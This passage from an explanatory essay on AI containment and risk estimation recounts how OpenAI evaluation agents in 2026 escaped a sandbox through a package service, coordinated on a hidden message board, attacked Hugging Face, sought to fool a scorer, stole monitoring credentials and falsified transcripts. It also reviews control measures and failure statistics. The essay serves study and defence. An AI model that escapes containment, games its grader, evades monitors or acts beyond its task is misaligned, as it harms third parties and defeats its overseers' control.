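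They also argued that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only enough of the world for one plan to work, whereas a verifier has to cover every harmful effect the specification rules out. The AI's understanding might also be in a form that no person could audit.

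Their best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down, so people can examine and test them. The written list can still be incomplete. The proofs about WPA2, for example, were correct but left out the moment when a device installs its key.

Modelling people is especially hard. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one. The lawyer might check the date or might trust the summary, and the verifier would have to find the agent safe in both cases. The guarantee would then hold whatever the lawyer did, but the verifier could approve hardly any summary unless something else established that it was accurate. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of the paper's authors, asked how anyone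 would build such a model of human psychology or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Another commenter accepted much of the criticism but thought the plan could still help with software security.

### Where the work stands

The main public funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has also moved towards software security. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work in critical industries behind verified "gatekeepers", and ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI for this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that this work seemed much less valuable. ARIA cancelled it and put more into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was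 a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and made cybersecurity the first application. As AI takes over more of the proving, she expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is also developing tools to help them find hidden assumptions. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

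In December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams, through its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, to build security software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated threat models. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they verify. Moon and Varshney want to extend their method to larger frameworks such as LangChain, which may have dozens of kinds of action, compared with four in PocketFlow.

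## OpenAI's evaluation sandbox in 2026

Moon and Varshney's layer offers an agent a short list of actions and checks each one. OpenAI's test environment instead gave each agent a whole computer and restricted what that computer could connect to. In July 2026, hundreds of these agents got past the restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The environment as designed

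The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has to break into a program and bring back a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters and instructions that restrain its public products. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

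Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer in the cloud. For many tasks the sandbox had no direct internet connection, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. But agents often need to install software packages from the internet, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Agents requested packages from Artifactory, which could fetch them from outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that Artifactory had internet access for this limited purpose.

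OpenAI's engineers had thought hard about the sandbox itself. In a public talk on 1 July, one of them, Abhishek Bhardwaj, warned that an overzealous model might try to take control of the machine it was running on. He recommended giving each sandbox its own small virtual machine, the technology news site The Stack reported after the attack.

The design could keep agents off the internet and away from one another only under some further assumptions, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have written down as such:

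- The package service would only deliver packages.
- Agents in separate runs couldn't communicate through anything they shared.
- The supporting software had no unknown flaws that the agents could find.

The assumption about communication was doubtful from the start. Many runs used the same credentials for the package service, and METR pointed out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Assuming that no agent would find an unknown flaw was also risky, because OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find flaws.

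### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive that it couldn't reach. It tried to get them through the package service and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes on 13 May and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. The credentials OpenAI had given the agents already let them write to the service, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

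By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. They shared what they learned on the message board. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service.

OpenAI had several chances to notice how serious this was:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board or did not grasp its significance.
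- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and discovered that it was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents knocked the package service offline. The next day responders found that the agents had taken administrator control. They rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and removed the shared credentials, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

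The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Less than two days later agents were using it to reach the internet again, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new message board.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did next. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the new board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others.

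On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running their own programs on its servers. By 13 July they had done this on 41 servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

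Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The security company Bitdefender noted that Hugging Face's own AI-based security tools spotted the unusual activity. Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), it went to the police without knowing who was responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe.

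OpenAI found out because the agents had also attacked its own research computers. Unusual activity there set off an alert on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day.

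### The role of unsolved tasks

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the people who built the test suspected that some of those were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

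The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI gave some of them far more reasoning time than its customers can get, and those that worked longest were the most likely to end up on the board. Training had also rewarded some agents for breaking the rules. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research prototype.

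METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to find the solutions online. Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier.

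The environment therefore also rested on the assumption that the agents could finish their work inside it, since an agent with a solvable task has less reason to look for a way out. Some agents with access to the board refused to join in, but others recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway.

### Which guarantees failed

OpenAI didn't publish exact guarantees for its sandboxes. The guarantees in the table are reconstructed from its description of the environment and from the purpose of each part.

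| What the agents did | Guarantee | Still true? | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another on the package service, from May | No agent can enter another agent's sandbox | Yes | End run |
| Reached the internet through the package service, in May and July | No sandbox can connect directly to the internet | Yes | End run |
| Took administrator control of the package service, 26 June | Ordinary users can't administer the service | No | In-model attack |
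| Took control of the virtual machine around a sandbox, 9 July | An agent's code stays inside its sandbox | No | In-model attack |
| Broke out of the package service onto the server beneath it, 19 July | Programs in the service can't control the server | No | In-model attack |

The clearest end run came on 9 July. An agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package service. In the earlier notation, H is a direct connection and L is an agent acting on the outside world. The controls prevented H in every known attempt, but L still happened.

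This end run depended on an in-model attack against another product, JFrog's package service. The service was supposed to fetch packages, but the agents exploited flaws in it to send other traffic, which got around OpenAI's network block. The May message board is a purer example of an end run, because the agents used the service with the permissions they had.

The attack of 19 July differs from the others because it used a recently disclosed Linux flaw rather than a zero-day. OpenAI could have prevented it by updating the server sooner.

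One could also describe the whole breakout as an in-model attack. OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" and wrote in its technical report that the controls were meant to address unauthorised outbound traffic. If these statements amount to a guarantee that no agent could reach the internet by any route, the guarantee was false. The agents used only the computers and services that OpenAI gave them.

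The staff who started the tests probably relied on this broader promise, and so did Hugging Face, without knowing that the environment existed. The narrower guarantees are more useful for deciding what to repair, because they show that a stronger block on direct connections would not have kept the agents in.

### Was the environment ever isolated?

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, which it attributed to unexpected coordination between agents, previously unknown flaws in supporting software and indirect network paths. The flaws were real. Willison (2026) noted that JFrog credited OpenAI with eight of them in the release notes for its repaired software.

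Several critics replied that the environment had never been isolated. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that a sandbox with access to a package service wasn't truly sealed off. She had audited safety systems for nuclear plants, which often use air gaps, and said that technology companies have a very different idea of what is safe.

Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents didn't need a live connection to the service. They could have asked people or other agents outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only location. He also said high-security tests normally use a *data diode*, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

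The critics have the better explanation of how the agents got out in July. Although each flaw may have been new, agents had been reaching the internet through the package service since May, and by 27 June responders knew that agents were using the service to move around the network. In early July OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found but left the service able to reach the internet, so agents only needed to find another flaw. A read-only store with no internet connection would have closed this route whatever flaws its software had. It would also have prevented the message board, since agents couldn't have written to it.

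Read-only packages would have slowed some research, and OpenAI said its controls had balanced security against usefulness. Babcock and colleagues had warned ten years earlier that developers who found isolation inconvenient might connect something themselves.

The computer scientist Cal Newport went further and argued that there was no rogue agent, only sloppiness at OpenAI, because ExploitGym systems are built to break into servers. His argument is less convincing because a poorly sealed environment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they attacked a company they knew had nothing to do with their assignment. It also doesn't explain the scale of the attack, which depended on agents sharing discoveries that few of them could have made alone.

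Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the prompt it gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell how clearly OpenAI had told the agents to stay inside the test.

### Independent controls

OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

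The July environment had several controls, but too many of them depended on the package service. Agents could communicate across runs just by using the service as OpenAI had set it up. Flaws in the service let them bypass the network block and later helped them gain administrator access to other research systems. The monitoring wasn't fully separate either, since the agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool.

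OpenAI's first repairs removed the shared weakness. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym, required a small virtual machine for every sandbox in the research environment, and took the package service out of that environment. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research prototype. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in August, and its largest planned run was still on hold afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

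The longer-term plan puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. It also bars sandboxes and compromised services from changing their own network limits. Any supporting service that remains must be isolated, restricted or replaced so that it can't become a less protected way out.

### Monitoring and stopping the agents

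OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitors would catch future incidents, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

Agents may also learn to tamper with the records that monitors read. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the agent transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI said none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its own graders and monitors use.

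On 27 June, nobody acted on the alert. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This change seems more important than a better detector, because responders in June had already found the message board and still let the run continue.

In November OpenAI added a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to intervene, and how output also stops if the system fails. In July almost all the delay came before anyone decided to intervene, since the agents had been on the internet for 11 days when the alert of 19 July went off.

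### An offline environment

Despite the repairs of July and August, a research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a major training run. Preparing such documentation might have required someone to write down what the package service was assumed not to do.

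On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had moved its frontier training to an environment with no live internet access. This was close to what Khlaaf and Keirstead had asked for. OpenAI then set its strongest models to attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models still found ways to escape the hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.

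Those results lend some support to OpenAI's side. Removing an obvious connection is necessary, but an environment its designers consider offline can still contain paths they don't know about. An OpenAI employee had told Booth in July that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might try. Finding the new paths in a deliberate test was much better for OpenAI than hearing about them from another company.

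By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). According to the article, the July incident had shown that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models.

### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta

Other AI companies had the same problem. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use, as Booth reported. The company realised this after one of its researchers received an email from the model. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios.

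Cases at three companies make it harder to blame the problem on carelessness at OpenAI alone, though several companies may build their test environments too loosely.

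## How much risk unknown routes add

Before July 2026, nobody at OpenAI could have looked up the chance that an agent would find an unknown flaw in the package service. There are still ways to estimate the risk from unknown routes. Most of these methods are rough, and some fail when the attacker is intelligent, but they can show when a safety claim is too confident and which of two designs is probably safer.

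### One open route is enough

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a building has 50 doors, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being unlocked on a given night. A guard who tried any single door would almost certainly find it locked, but the chance that at least one is unlocked is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 percent.

Testing reduces the risk only from entrances that testers think of. If they check and lock 45 of the 50, the other five still leave a risk of about 5 percent. That figure is probably too low, because nobody has looked at those five. If each has a 20 percent chance of being open, the risk is 67 percent, even though the test report correctly lists the other 45 as locked.

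Closing a route also changes what the attacker does next. Eliezer Yudkowsky called a version of this problem in AI design the *nearest unblocked strategy*. In Arbital's article of that name, designers add a penalty meant to rule out an AI's best plan, and the AI may then choose the most similar plan that doesn't trigger the penalty. For example, an AI that is meant to make people happy but forbidden to give them heroin may find another drug with almost the same effect. Similarly, when a government bans a profitable practice, companies sometimes switch to one that barely satisfies the wording of the law.

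According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the problem is foreseeable when an AI searches for anything that achieves its goal, there are too many similar plans for anyone to list, and the AI has no complete description of what people value. Noughts and crosses is simple enough to avoid the problem, because designers could forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job.

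OpenAI's agents followed this pattern in July. After engineers blocked one flaw, the agents took less than two days to find a replacement. Human attackers have less time and money, so closing a route can still stop them if the remaining routes take more of either. The article recommends giving an AI a list of permitted actions instead of a growing list of forbidden ones, as Moon and Varshney's containment layer does.

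### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

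Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". In their example, the argument looks solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, a catastrophe is unlikely, again with a chance of one in a thousand. The result is:

P(X) = (10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 1.001 × 10<sup>−6</sup>

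The risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the estimate.

An error rate of one in a thousand is fairly optimistic. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful with drugs, yet studies suggest they get the dose wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time.

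One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agreed that this can happen with ordinary estimates. But one in a billion is so close to zero that nearly any other figure would be higher.

Another objection is that the problem seems hopeless because every argument might be flawed. They replied that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is one in a thousand, the doubt adds one in a billion to the risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much is at stake.

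Ord and colleagues applied the formula to fears that a particle collider might destroy humanity. Security differs because attackers look for mistakes in the security argument. If the argument is flawed, the chance of a loss may therefore be much higher than one in a thousand. If that chance were one in two, the overall risk in the example would be about one in 2,000.

The formula also applies to proofs. A proof that harm is impossible means that P(X | A) is zero, but P(X) can still be above zero. Ord and colleagues broke the soundness of an argument into three parts:

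P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

T means that the underlying theory is good enough for the purpose, M that the model built on it is good enough, and C that the calculations are correct. SIKE had a problem with its theory, because its designers wrongly believed that no efficient attack existed. The WPA2 proofs had a problem with their model, which left out key installation. A bug in a proof checker is a problem with the calculations.

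Suppose, using invented figures, that a containment proof has a 99.9 percent chance of resting on a good theory, a 95 percent chance of using a good model and a 99.9 percent chance of correct calculations. Suppose also that if any of these fails, an attacker has a one in ten chance of causing harm. The overall risk is then about 0.52 percent. A proof checker that made calculation errors a thousand times rarer would lower it only to 0.51 percent, whereas raising the chance of a good model to 99 percent would lower it to 0.12 percent.

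### Layers that fail together

Two protective layers that each fail 1 percent of the time will fail together once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent. But a single event may defeat both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from such events, there are two ways for both layers to fail:

- A shared event defeats both, with a probability of 0.1 × 1 percent, or 0.1 percent.
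- The layers fail separately at the same time, with a probability of 0.9 percent × 0.9 percent, or about 0.008 percent.

The total is about 0.11 percent, 11 times the figure for independent layers. Adding more layers hardly helps if the same event defeats them all:

| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
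| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

Halving the share of common-cause failures would reduce the risk with two layers to about 0.06 percent, lower than any number of extra layers could bring it. But the share is hard to estimate for attacks that haven't happened yet, and an intelligent attacker will look for the weakness the layers have in common. OpenAI called for independent controls after its agents used one package service to get around several existing controls.

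Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether techniques for making AI models safe have common weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques under seven conditions that might make them fail. Five of the techniques were:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- *AI feedback*: another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
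- *Weak-to-strong training*: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- *Debate*: two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.

The table shows which conditions could defeat each of these techniques, in Dung and Mai's judgement.

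| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIs collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
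| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fit easily into how companies already train models, but the three methods have almost all the same weaknesses, so using them together adds much less safety than it might seem to. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, and only the last condition clearly defeats both. Dung and Mai wanted more research on combining them, although nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

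The other two techniques had fewer weaknesses, but each has a major drawback. *Scientist AI* would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, but would probably be less capable than ordinary models. *Iterated amplification* is expensive because it relies on people to break hard tasks into easier ones.

These are judgements, and Dung and Mai called their analysis exploratory. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its table rates iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but according to the text, AIs working on separate subtasks might deceive and collude. A shared weakness also doesn't mean two techniques will always fail together. The analysis is still enough to rule out multiplying the techniques' failure rates as if they were independent.

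### Counting the flaws an attacker needs

*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) defines k as the smallest number of different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a particular target. Counting flaws this way avoids having to estimate how likely each one is.

In the main example, an attacker on the internet wants to control server 2. A firewall blocks outside connections to server 2 but lets anyone reach server 1. Server 1 runs a website and SSH, a program for logging in remotely, and server 2 also runs SSH. None of the software has a known flaw, so an ordinary security scan would find nothing wrong.

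The table compares two ways of setting up server 1. In the first, anyone can connect to SSH. In the second, a filter accepts SSH connections only from approved addresses.

| Route to server 2 | Flaws needed without the filter | Flaws needed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Through the website, then SSH on server 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Through SSH on server 1, then SSH on server 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Through the firewall, then SSH on server 2 | 2 | 2 |
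| Smallest number (k) | 1 | 2 |

Both servers run SSH, so without the filter an attacker needs only one flaw in SSH. Adding the filter means the attacker needs a flaw in the filter as well. The extra rule had seemed pointless when the analysis covered only known flaws.

The count can also reveal less obvious mistakes. In another of the paper's examples, an attacker needs two unknown flaws to reach an important server, and the owner wants to add a backup. In one location the backup leaves k at 2. In another it raises k to 3, because the attacker has to compromise both machines by a longer route. In a third it lowers k to 1, because the attacker can reach the backup's part of the network through a known flaw and the backup has direct access to the original.

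Wang and colleagues treated all unknown flaws as equally likely, though some programs are much safer than others. They suggested requiring a larger k (the minimum number of zero-days needed to compromise an asset) when attackers have more zero-days available. Stuxnet used four to spread, so a k of 2 would not necessarily have stopped its makers. JFrog credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws in JFrog's package service, so a low k is even less reassuring against AI agents.

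A more basic limit is that the count covers only the routes on the analyst's map. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues noted in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the method assumes a complete map of possible attacks, and that finding the exact value of k is computationally intractable. Suppose a technician plugs an infected USB drive into server 2 and runs a file on it. The attacker may then need no unknown flaws, but the table still gives k as 2. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their model is designed for attacks over a network. An analyst can add a USB drive as a possible user mistake only if they have thought of it.

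### Estimating what testers have missed

Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The *Good–Turing estimate* says that the chance of the next observation being of a new kind is roughly:

N<sub>1</sub> / N

The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about N<sub>1</sub>/N, where N is the number of observations so far and N<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose testers have broken into a company's network 200 times by 64 different routes, 30 of which they used only once. The chance that the next break-in will use a new route is about 30/200, or 15 percent.

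We can see why this works by imagining, for each of the 200 break-ins, that it happened last. Its route would have been new only if no other break-in had used it, which is true of 30 of them.

This estimates how often new routes will turn up, not how many there are. To estimate the minimum number of species they have missed, ecologists use a related formula, N<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / 2N<sub>2</sub>, where N<sub>2</sub> is the number of species seen exactly twice. If 20 of the company's routes had appeared exactly twice, the estimate would be at least about 22 undiscovered routes.

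Both formulas assume that future break-ins will resemble past ones. That is reasonable while the same testers keep using the same methods on an unchanged network. A falling estimate then shows that those methods are running out of new routes to find. It's a bad assumption about an attacker who adapts. If the company closes all 64 known routes, the chance that the next break-in uses a new one rises from 15 percent to 100 percent, because no others are left.

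The estimate can also create false confidence when everyone has looked in the same place. All 17 malware frameworks that ESET counted on air-gapped networks moved data by USB drive. No medium appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next framework will use a new medium is 0/17, or zero. Yet researchers have shown that sound, light, heat and radio can carry data too.

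### How long zero-days last

The best-known data on real zero-days come from the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). A private research group gave RAND information on more than 200 *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw, covering 2002 to 2016. The flaws were unknown to the public when the group found them, and more than half were still unknown when the data ended.

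An exploit stayed usable for an average of 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87 percent of the flaws in a typical stockpile within 90 days, about 5.7 percent within a year, and 40 percent over the full 14 years. After finding a usable flaw, researchers typically needed 22 days to write a working exploit.

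These numbers matter to governments that keep zero-days for spying. Reporting a flaw lets the maker repair it, but the government loses a way to attack its enemies. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that prompt disclosure would have relatively little benefit if intelligence agencies saw similar numbers, but that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual. RAND measured how often somebody disclosed a flaw publicly, whereas critics of stockpiling worry more about foreign agencies finding the same flaw in secret.

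### Are flaws sparse or dense?

The value of repairing a flaw depends partly on how many others there are. Each repair removes a good part of what attackers can use if flaws are *sparse*, but if they are *dense*, attackers can find another.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws that are all equally easy to find. If you know of one and somebody else finds ten at random, the chance that yours is among them is 50 percent. If the program has 1,000 flaws, the chance is 1 percent. A low rate of rediscovery could therefore mean that the program has many flaws.

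The low rate could also mean that flaws are very hard to find, and Ablon and Bogart noted that both explanations might be true. Another reason they suggested is that private groups may look for different flaws from researchers who publish their findings, and automatic testing often finds different flaws from those that people find by reading code. Two teams could then find mostly different flaws even in a program that has few.

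Evidence from 2026 favours the view that flaws are dense, at least in large programs. In September Google fixed 230 flaws in its Chrome browser, including one that attackers were already using (Markovic, 2026, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day*). Chrome is one of the most closely examined programs in the world, so less popular software probably has many undiscovered flaws too. But the number fixed doesn't show how many remain. Fixing 230 flaws would leave attackers with far fewer options if there were 300 in total, but would hardly affect them if there were 30,000.

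The makers of the leading AI models have reason to hope that the supply of unknown flaws will shrink. In an August letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories wrote that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). They described a "defenders' window" in which quick action could make systems much safer, but they also expected AI attacks to become more numerous and complicated within months. The supply will shrink only if defenders remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

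### What AI-driven discovery changed in 2026

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The annual count had stayed between 60 and 100 for several years. These counts include only the attacks that somebody noticed, so the true numbers are higher.

The discovery of flaws sped up sharply in 2026. Google found that public disclosures of all kinds of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in the cybersecurity news site The Record. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI had measurably changed the pace of discovery and exploitation. AI was also changing which flaws people found. Half of the flaws AI discovered could let an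 attacker run programs remotely on somebody else's computer, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

Attacks increased as well. Attackers used 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. These totals appear broader than the annual zero-day counts and appear to include flaws that attackers used only after publication.

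Google's researchers thought the rise might be due to attackers finding it easier to use AI on flaws that were already public, rather than to "a flood of new zero-days". When a company releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. AI speeds up that comparison. OpenAI's agents used a flaw of this kind in Linux on 19 July.

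So far, the statistics show a clearer increase in the danger from known flaws than from unknown ones. They may understate the danger from unknown flaws, because defenders often discover a zero-day attack long after it begins, and a skilled attacker would use valuable zero-days sparingly to avoid revealing them.

AI could make RAND's rediscovery rates out of date. The people who found flaws between 2002 and 2016 differed from one another in skills and habits, which kept the overlap low. If thousands of people run similar models on the same code, they may find many of the same flaws within weeks. A secret stockpile of flaws would then lose its value sooner, and repairing a flaw would protect more people. No comparable figures exist yet to show whether this is happening.

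### New weaknesses in cryptography

Most of the flaws in these statistics are programming mistakes, which a maker can usually fix one product at a time. A weakness in a widely used encryption method is a common-cause failure on a much larger scale, because many products rely on the same few methods.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with the Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targeted a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

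*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on Matthew Green's cryptography blog, explained that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. A modest speedup of an attack, as with AES, is harder to check because experts still have to read the theorem even when a machine has checked the proof.

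On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no immediate threat. The next day, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week.

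On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that tests of unreleased models at each company had turned up weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These are mathematical weaknesses, as old as the methods themselves. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They did not name the affected methods or say how much the weaknesses reduce their security.

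If the attacks break a method's promised level of security, they are in-model attacks, like the one on SIKE, and users will have to replace the method. Two layers of encryption that both rely on it would fail together.

The joint statement doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, that would be an early sign that AI speeds up rediscovery, though one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

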